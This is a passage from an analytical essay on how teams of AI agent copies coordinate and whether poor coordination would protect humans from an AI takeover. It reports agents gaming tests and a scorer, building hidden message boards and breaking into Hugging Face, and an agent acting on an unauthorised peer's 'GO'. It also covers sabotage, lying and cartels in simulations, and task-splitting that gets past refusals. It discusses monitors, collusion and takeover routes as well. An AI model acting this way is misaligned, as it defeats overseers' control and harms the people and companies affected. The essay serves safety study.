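| AI Village | 2025 to 2026 | Mostly not | Mostly the agents | Moderate | False memories spread |
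| Anthropic's bug hunt | Mythos Preview | Yes | The agents | Low | About as efficient as separate agents |
| Anthropic's games | Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | Yes | Mostly the agents | High | Older models' changes clashed, and most newer models worked apart |
| Anthropic's conflicting instructions | Sonnet 4.6 to Mythos 5 | Yes | Nobody | Incompatible tasks | Sabotage, then truces with newer models |
| Carlini's compiler | Opus 4.6 | Yes | One engineer | Low, then high | Worked after Carlini found a way to divide the last part |
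| Cursor's database | Grok 4.5 | Yes | Engineers | High | A new scaffold removed nearly all conflicts |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Unreleased | Yes | Partly OpenAI's staff | Low between groups | Solved the problem |
| The message board that METR studied | Unreleased | About 95% | The agents | Mixed | Broke into Hugging Face but could not fool the scorer |

Most rows differ from each other in several ways at once, so comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons between studies. Kim and colleagues used the same models and scaffolds for finance and Minecraft, so the task explains the difference in their results. Cursor kept the same model and changed how the agents were organised. The choice of model mattered most in the exchange of information, where copies of o3 withheld information that copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro sent freely.

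Two kinds of failure recur across model generations. Copies repeat or undo one another's work, and facts that one agent has do not affect the final decision. Even the July agents had the first problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another's programs were blocking its queue: "They ignored our pause requests."

Current programming tools also divide work badly. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run of Kimi Code in which the main agent had to rebuild a program that highlights text in log files. The agent assigned 17 subagents to investigate the program's behaviour and none to write code. It waited for all their reports and was still planning when the run ended, so the result passed 0 of 785 tests. The most common problem in the study's task-orchestration category was putting too much effort into some parallel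 jobs and too little into the essential ones. This accounted for 39.8% of the patterns the study recorded for Claude Code.

### The argument that training will fix coordination

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) argues that hand-written scaffolds are a temporary solution. At the time, Anthropic's research tool relied on long prompts that gave subagents fixed roles, such as searching or adding citations, and specified how many the lead agent should start. Epoch AI compares this to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people used to add to GPT-4 prompts. Developers later trained models to reason without being asked, and Epoch AI expects them to do the same for teamwork.

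It gives two reasons. Developers have a great deal of computing power for training and could use some of it to let copies practise working together. Teams would also be more flexible if the agents decided how to split a task and settle conflicts, because they know more about the task than a programmer who wrote the rules in advance.

Developers also have a motive to fix these failures. On Anthropic's internal test, the research tool did 90.2% better than a single copy of Claude Opus 4. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement in such systems to this extra computing. Epoch AI expects large gains only on work that splits into parts with little shared context. It believes most economically valuable work splits this way, but says the share is an open question.

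### How to train a team

Developers would use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to make the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. The obvious reward for a team is the quality of its final result, but this creates the problem of working out which agents' behaviour deserves the reward, known as credit assignment.

Suppose ten subagents each independently do their part correctly 90% of the time, and the team succeeds only if all ten do. The team will succeed in about 35% of its attempts (0.9^10). In an average failed attempt, about 8.5 of the ten subagents will have done their part correctly, but a reward based only on the team's result would discourage what all ten did. These errors in the reward average out over enough attempts, but learning is slow and unstable.

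The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided this problem in Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can run up to 100 subagents without predefined roles. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were earlier versions of the model whose weights stayed fixed, and the orchestrator learned to work with whatever they returned, as with any other tool's output.

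The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × P + λ₂ × F + R.

*R* measures the quality of the final result. *P* rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator that is bad at delegating may otherwise learn to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But an orchestrator could earn *P* by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so *F* rewards the share of subtasks that subagents finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only *R*.

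Moonshot also measured the orchestrator's time limit in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and they take 20, 20 and 50 steps, the total is 51 critical steps. If it divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 30 steps and the total falls to 31. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, but not to use less computing power, since both versions take 91 steps in all.

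This method teaches a model to manage subagents that report to it. It doesn't teach the subagents to write better reports, nor does it teach copies of equal rank to settle a disagreement.

### What trained teams gained

K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with its swarm and 60.6% as a single copy. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the swarm raised its score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. The swarm also did better than a single agent that cleared its context whenever it became too full, so extra room for information was probably not its only advantage.

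These comparisons did not give both sides the same amount of computing. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. The comparison is also between a trained swarm and a single agent, so it does not separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having a team.

K2.5 did less well in an outside test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which had ten models direct subagents from the same pool on eight kinds of task. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but came ninth in average accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. The set-up differed from K2.5's training, because the orchestrators could not use tools themselves and the subagents ran on various models. Still, the test suggests that K2.5 had learned to delegate readily without becoming equally good at it. Across all ten models, the weakest step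 was combining the subagents' results.

Moonshot has since raised the limit on subagents to 300 with K2.6, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026. A higher limit is not evidence of better coordination. The survey found no other company that had publicly described training an orchestrator in this way.

OpenAI trains its frontier models to delegate to subagents and exchange messages with them. A later paper, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), compared its models alone and in teams at equal cost. GPT-5.6 Sol had to build whole programs for 60 tasks, 30 drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. It worked either alone or with permission to use up to 20 copies of itself as subagents, and the programs were graded on hidden tests. Lyu, Yin and Zhang repeated one of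 the benchmarks with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Subagents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. A smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 had similar results.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it did not require a team. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. The single agent had stopped checking the original too soon, and when the researchers told it to examine the original thoroughly before starting, it passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without this instruction, and subagents added only two percentage points.

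### Agents that learned to defer

Agents trained to work together can also start doing so where developers don't want it. OpenAI found that some agents left one another messages during training even when they had not been given the collaboration tool. Usually one agent saved a note for its own use, and another found it and learned that it could communicate the same way. The more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were meant to keep separate, became much more common as training went on. OpenAI believes that the habit began with training on authorised teamwork, where collaborating helps.

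Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks training agents to serve as subagents played an important part in making them defer to others. One case from July fits this view well. An agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's servers but recognised that this was outside its task and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, wrote "GO" on the message board and gave it six minutes. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

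OpenAI's explanation comes from reviewing past training runs, so it is plausible but unproven. If it is right, it supports Epoch AI's prediction in one respect, because a tendency to collaborate carried over from small authorised teams to an unplanned group of hundreds. But an agent that obeys any peer is easy to mislead, and OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Future copies may therefore work together better in teams that developers set up and worse in groups that form on their own.

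Other kinds of team training could make agents less cooperative. Anderson warns that rewarding each agent for its own contribution gives agents a reason to exaggerate what they did or hide useful work from the others. Training against rivals can also encourage conflict. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

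### Why the failures might persist

Anthropic holds that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from making each agent well behaved. People have developed norms, reputations and courts over thousands of years, and training models on text about these does not necessarily give the models the same habits.

Anthropic also points out that correcting one failure can worsen another. In one of its tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could discover this only by noticing that that scout's reports contradicted the others'. Distrusting a source that disagrees with the rest helps an agent in this test but hurts it in a hidden-profile task, where the member who disagrees with the group may hold the decisive fact. Training an agent simply to be more or less trusting would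 improve one result and worsen the other.

A model can learn when to trust another agent. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic also found that performance on hidden-profile tasks rose with intelligence, and Mythos 5 was by far the best Claude model at them. Epoch AI predicts that developers will train models to coordinate, so its argument doesn't require coordination to appear by itself. Anthropic says its results give no reason to think the failures are permanent, though somebody will have to fix them.

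Another reason for doubt is that some stronger models have cooperated less than weaker ones. Copies of o3 completed far fewer tasks together than copies of o3-mini, and the Mythos models often locked other copies out before making peace. More communication does not always help strong models either. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic in which each urgent patient had an agent. To succeed, an agent had to book its patient in time and find a new slot for whoever lost an appointment. Teams of Claude Opus 5 succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could use only shared notes and the calendar, but 69.5% when they could also message one another.

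These agents served different people, so they are a better test of how agents share resources than of how copies pursue one goal. Their failures were also easy to correct. Three added instructions, including one to book an appointment before ending the call, raised the score of Opus 5's messaging teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single coordinator serving every patient had scored 84.3%, apparently without those instructions. Both payments and clearer instructions made copies of o3 share more, and OpenAI's later research model shared its discoveries freely. Reluctance to cooperate therefore seems to depend on how developers train and instruct a model, and is not an inevitable result of greater ability.

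However, the remedies were specific to each setting. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, agents for different researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The best remedy was a team lead who ranked the jobs by value, which would not help a clinic whose agents failed to finish their bookings. A developer who wants agents to coordinate in unfamiliar situations needs training that carries over from one situation to another. So far, the evidence that training can carry over this way comes mostly from agents cooperating when they were not supposed to.

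The third objection is that developers have less commercial reason to make teams work if better models gain less from teamwork. Lyu and colleagues' results support that premise, as do Kim and colleagues' findings that teams helped least where a single agent already did well.

The reply is that customers will give better models harder work. Lyu and colleagues also kept agents working for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. On one, the team did clearly better than the single agent even at equal cost, because the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file while the team had divided it into parts. On tasks where the single agent also divided its code, the gap was small or reversed. Speed matters too, and Epoch AI notes that AI developers particularly want it because faster experiments speed up progress on the next model.

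This objection seems stronger for some kinds of coordination than others. Companies have a clear reason to improve an orchestrator that divides up a long job, and less reason to teach thousands of equals to govern themselves. But the July agents suggest that training for orchestration can accidentally produce some self-government too.

### What training could and could not remove

Poor handoffs and withheld facts look like failures that training could mostly remove. The groups in Li and colleagues' study succeeded once every agent had to disclose what it knew, so they could already use the information. In the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls, often through different people. In 80% of these cases that Opus 5's teams failed to book in time, one agent eventually held every fact that made the case urgent but did not act. Instructions largely corrected this.

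Other problems arise in any group, including human ones. When an agent needs a fact that only another agent has, no amount of training will let it answer without a message. Training can teach agents to ask and to word their messages well, but they still have to write and read them. As a group grows, its members also have to leave more unread, and an agent can't always tell in advance which detail will matter to another.

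Conflicting edits are similar. If each agent picks one of a program's 1,000 files at random to change, the chance that a given agent picks the same file as another is 0.9% with 10 agents and 39% with 500. Copies tend to make the same choices, so in practice they might clash more often. Locks, separate files and coordinators can all reduce such clashes, but each either slows the work or risks producing parts that don't fit together. A well-trained group would choose better among these arrangements, but it would still face some delay or some risk of mismatched parts.

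New kinds of model might make it easier for copies to communicate. Epoch AI does not rule out future designs that handle parallel work inside a single model, and Dwarkesh Patel imagined copies that exchange internal states instead of text, which could let a handoff carry far more information than a written note. But two copies that start changing the same file at the same time would still have to find out about each other and decide whose change to keep.

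## Whether poor coordination would protect humans

If copies of one model kept getting in each other's way even as they became very capable, humans might be safe from a takeover, however many copies there were. This argument assumes that large groups of copies waste much of their effort and that overpowering humans would take close coordination.

Few writers have argued from the recorded failures of agent teams that poor coordination would protect humans. Sceptics more often argue that AIs would have no reason to trust each other, or that people could design them not to cooperate. One writer on LessWrong considered whether teams of AIs would suffer from management overhead and mutiny, but thought this would do little to reduce the risk, because human organisations have the same problems and still win wars and build nuclear bombs, which no individual could do.

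### Keeping a secret among millions

The argument is most convincing where a takeover depends on secrecy, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Suppose that each copy that knows of a plan has a one-in-a-million chance each year of giving it away, perhaps by leaving notes where a person finds them. If these slips are independent, the probability that *n* copies keep the secret for a year is 0.999999^*n*, which is 99.9% for 1,200 copies, about 50% for 700,000, and practically zero for 100 million. The plotters could keep most copies ignorant of the plan, but would then lose the advantage of numbers unless they tricked the others into helping.

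Agents' mistakes protect humans only if somebody notices them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages on a service inside OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running during these tests.

### Drexler's case against automatic collusion

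Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that several very capable AI systems would not inevitably collude against the people using them. He made this argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), disputing what many people who worry about takeover have assumed. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, and the table compares them with the July agents' situation.

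| Collusion is easier when | The July agents |
|---|---|
| Few actors have to take part | No, about 1,200 used the message board |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | Partly. The attack went on without those that refused, but any agent could have reported it |
| The actors are similar | Yes, about 95% ran on one model |
| They can communicate freely | Not by design, but they built their own channel |
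| They decide repeatedly and see what others do | Yes, through the board |
| They all know that these conditions hold | Partly, from reading the board |

Drexler wants developers to create the opposite conditions. Different systems would propose plans, criticise them and check the results, with few ways to communicate and no memory of earlier rounds. Any one critic could expose a lie. He says developers also have ordinary reasons to work this way, because competing proposals and independent checks improve the results.

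Drexler's argument shows that people could prevent collusion, but not that collusion is unlikely when they don't try. It is also weakest for copies. A reader objected that copies would have no reason to betray one another. Drexler replied that copies will always "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same answer to the same question, and that for some purposes people must treat several copies as a single source. He thought limits on communication could still stop copies from coordinating on a plan that required new information.

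Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, answered that twenty systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it. He accepted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asked how those weaker systems could stop the stronger ones that would follow. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help people build defences first. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, where each copy is only about as capable as a person and may not be able to outwit the people designing ways to prevent cooperation.

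The published objections to Karnofsky on trust concern AIs with different owners. The critic who argued that tools for building trust between AIs would also help their overseers added that a company can inspect its own AI's internal workings, while another company's AI usually cannot, so the owner would know more about the AI than its potential allies would. Karnofsky replied that this assumed techniques for controlling AI that might not work. The critic did not conclude that humans would be safe, because he expected companies and states run largely by AI, which might be just as hard to keep in line with human interests.

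This objection, too, is weaker when the copies have a single owner. The July agents acted on messages from strangers even though any agent could post under any name.

### A hundred million copies

A large group of poorly coordinated copies could be very powerful or almost powerless, depending on how coordination losses grow with the size of the group. Suppose a test finds that 100 agents together do only as much as ten could with no coordination losses. At least three simple rules for how losses grow would fit this result.

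| Rule for a group of *n* agents | Output of 100 agents | Output of 100 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional loss: 0.1 × *n* | 10 | 10 million |
| Square root: √*n* | 10 | 10,000 |
| Ceiling: output stops rising at a few dozen agents | 10 | 10 |

*Output is the number of agents that would do the same work with no waste.*

If poor coordination wastes a fixed share of effort, such as 90%, 100 million copies would still do the work of 10 million, which is more than three times the size of the US armed forces. If total output instead has a ceiling, nearly all the extra copies would add nothing. The results of the test with 100 agents are consistent with both cases, so a large loss in a small team is poor evidence about a huge population.

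Anthropic's bug hunt suggests a proportional loss, or hardly any. Its 45 agents found about as many vulnerabilities per token as separate agents did, and more copies could have searched other software. About 10,000 agents were running in the group that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of a few dozen agents for every kind of work. But nobody gave the problem to a smaller group, so most of those agents may have contributed little.

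Other cases look more like a limit on how much extra agents can help. Sixteen copies of Claude were no more useful than one when they all hit the same bug in the Linux kernel, and Cursor's first team of twenty agents did the work of two or three. Doubling a team of Opus 5 copies from five to ten hardly made it faster at searching the web. When Paliskara and colleagues gave agents a shared computing budget, larger teams had fewer agents working, with about 2.6 in teams of 4 and 1.6 in teams of 16.

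Carlini and Cursor's engineers got past some of these ceilings by changing how the agents worked. No human engineer would knowingly redesign the scaffold for copies planning a takeover, but the copies could read about these solutions and try them.

A ceiling also applies to each project separately, so a hundred million copies could form 2.5 million teams of 40, and each team could earn money or search for vulnerabilities without consulting the rest. The ceiling would matter for a single plan whose parts all had to fit together. Even then, a few copies could make the plan and give simple orders to the others. The leading organiser in July did something like this when it sent out hundreds of assignments, though it could not make other agents accept them.

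### Harmful work that splits into parts

A lack of shared context can help an attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used copies of Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless, then gave these to other copies. Each copy saw only its own part, so it had less reason to refuse. The campaign kept going because the copies didn't know about the wider job, the same kind of ignorance that led copy B to ruin the booking system in the hotel example.

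Propaganda work is also easy to divide among agents. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of agents could infiltrate online communities, make an opinion look more popular than it is, and keep testing which messages work best. A thousand fake accounts can do much of this without communicating with one another. Their main coordination problem may be that they sound too similar, since copies often have the same idea. This could make them easier to catch with the swarm detectors that Schroeder and colleagues recommend.

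In both examples, people choose the target and benefit from the result, so neither is an AI takeover. But the examples show that a group of copies can do serious damage without coordinating perfectly.

Other parts of a takeover would be harder to divide. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader pointed out that AIs that had killed all humans would need to run power stations, transport fuel and build robots to replace worn-out ones, which the reader thought would take many thousands of humanlike robots and something like the economy of a city. Another replied that the AIs could rely on existing chips and scrap for decades. Even so, a robot factory is useless without power, so a group that coordinated badly would struggle far more with these tasks than with hacking or propaganda. AIs that kept humans alive to do the work would avoid much of the problem.

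### Opponents who can fight back

To defeat humans, AI copies would only have to coordinate well enough to beat opponents who also coordinate badly. One writer, responding to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected the United States and China to race for human-level AI, each afraid the other would get it first. Both would then have reasons to deploy it quickly and to hide problems from each other. The writer doubted that any organisation could quickly find useful work for a million new AI workers, but still considered a takeover plausible.

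Supervising large groups of agents is a coordination problem for people too. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that humans can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that governments should ban large swarms. Humans could use AI to watch AI, but teams of AI defenders might have the same coordination failures as the attackers. Defenders have one advantage, because much of their work is easy to divide. A monitor can read one agent's reasoning without consulting other monitors, and a single alarm may be enough to expose a plan.

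Humans can also cut communication channels and switch agents off. None of the team experiments described so far includes an opponent who does this deliberately. Zhou and colleagues came closest by blocking or damaging messages, but they set these faults in advance. A human opponent could find the most important channel, block it, and then look for whatever replaced it.

The events of July offer some evidence about how well this would work. OpenAI wiped out the agents' earlier message board without knowing it existed, and the agents had new ones within days. They used at least four boards on the same service and at least two places on the open internet, so blocking any one channel might not have stopped them. Clark expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems more often, and worries that these systems could help them develop harmful goals.

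Stopping the agents seems to have been much more effective. The attack lost its main coordinators on 12 July and ended the next day, though agents running on another model later exploited material the first group had left behind. Being able to switch agents off therefore protects people better than the agents' own mistakes do, as long as people control the computers and realise in time that they need to act.

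### How far the July attack went

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated the attack at OpenAI, fears that people could lose that control. In August 2026, she compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked for answers. Giving her personal view, she wrote that, by that comparison, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to keep a secret group running inside an AI company.

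Cotra expected agents to be capable of this within six months, but not of taking over the world by then. The group would next weaken the company's security and monitoring, and try to make newer, more capable models serve its interests. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control how the company built future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems.

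Much of the argument from poor coordination does not apply to this route. The group could start small, and humans would supply its computers and improve its members, so it would never have to organise 100 million copies from scratch.

However, it would have to stay hidden for a long time and pass its aims on to new models, and the evidence on both points is mixed. When Vaid gave a new agent only an earlier agent's notes, the habit of cheating mostly did not carry over. But the July agents rebuilt their message board after losing it. They had not tried to conceal a long-term plan from people, so their failure to hide is weak evidence about agents that would try to conceal one.

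A similarly alarming essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast describes three successive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI, the last of which took over part of the company's systems while humans remained largely unaware.

Sceptics think such language makes the agents sound too much like people. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says that "rogue" anthropomorphises agents and obscures more important issues. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), regards an agent as a fairly simple program and compares its long chain of steps to a game of telephone, in which the original goal gets garbled.

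Newport also warns against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value, because a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its action, and models are trained on many stories about AI conspiracies. This is a fair warning about the agents' motives, but the break-in still happened.

Several of Newport's readers thought he had misunderstood the swarm. He had described one program handing parts of its job to others, and later added a correction that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents. One reader pointed out that the agents had pursued a few technical aims persistently and intelligently, which does not look like a garbled goal. Another argued that talking about beliefs and goals is useful because it yields predictions. For example, the agents probably would not have done much of what they did if they had not believed that the scorer would check how they found their answers.

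The agents' goal is a better reason to doubt that they were halfway to a takeover. They were trying to get a good score on a test, and the attack did not help them do so. They also left many traces. Cotra replies that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and could easily have been more careful if they had been trying to fool people. But hundreds of agents joined because they could find the board and read it, so a better-hidden board would have attracted fewer of them.

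Cotra's "halfway" is also only an impression of how far agents' behaviour had moved in a few months, and the remaining steps could be much harder. Her warning is more persuasive about how quickly agents' willingness to cooperate in wrongdoing can change than about how close they are to overpowering humans.

### Many copies going wrong at once

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a danger that requires even less organisation. Anderson thinks a model could behave well in most contexts but badly in a particular one. If thousands of copies encountered that context at the same time, they could all turn harmful without having planned anything. This differs from many takeover arguments, which imagine an AI that secretly pursues the same harmful goal wherever it works.

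Bad behaviour could spread from one agent to another, as cheating did in Vaid's experiments, or many copies could encounter the same trigger. For example, an AI company's agents might all read the same file in its shared code, and something in that file might lead each of them to sabotage the company's work. They would act together without exchanging messages, so blocking their communication would not stop them. A test showing that the model has no consistent hidden goal would not rule this out either.

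Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy. That seems right, because copies that all go wrong in the same way would not necessarily divide up tasks, hide what they were doing or adapt when people responded. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents was easy to limit for now.

Anderson also argues, loosely following a post by Hu and Mallen on takeover risk from agent swarms, that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than ordinary agents. An agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone, but one with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Ambitious goals may also spread further within a swarm for the same reason. If people keep shutting swarms down, those that survive will be the most persistent and best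 hidden.

The evidence from July only partly supports this. Agents looked for help when they were stuck, and their message board returned, but the swarm kept to its modest goal of passing a test. An agent can also get stuck because its task is impossible, as these agents' tasks often were, rather than because its goal is ambitious.

### Harm without a plan

Poor coordination can also cause harm directly. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with all the fish. The next day, more captains will be tempted to ignore the warning. Agents that compete for customers or resources could face the same pressure. Bariach and Law point out that these agents lack the laws and reputations that restrain people.

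In their example, well-behaved agents lose out to badly behaved ones. Copies of a single model can cause trouble too, as Anthropic's copies did when they flooded a job queue or sabotaged one another's work. If they had been managing a hospital's computers, patients could have suffered even though no copy was trying to harm them.

A group may also be harder to stop than any of its members. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each accept human correction while the group does not. For example, a person might tell one agent to cancel a faulty order, and another agent that never saw the instruction might notice the order was missing and place it again.
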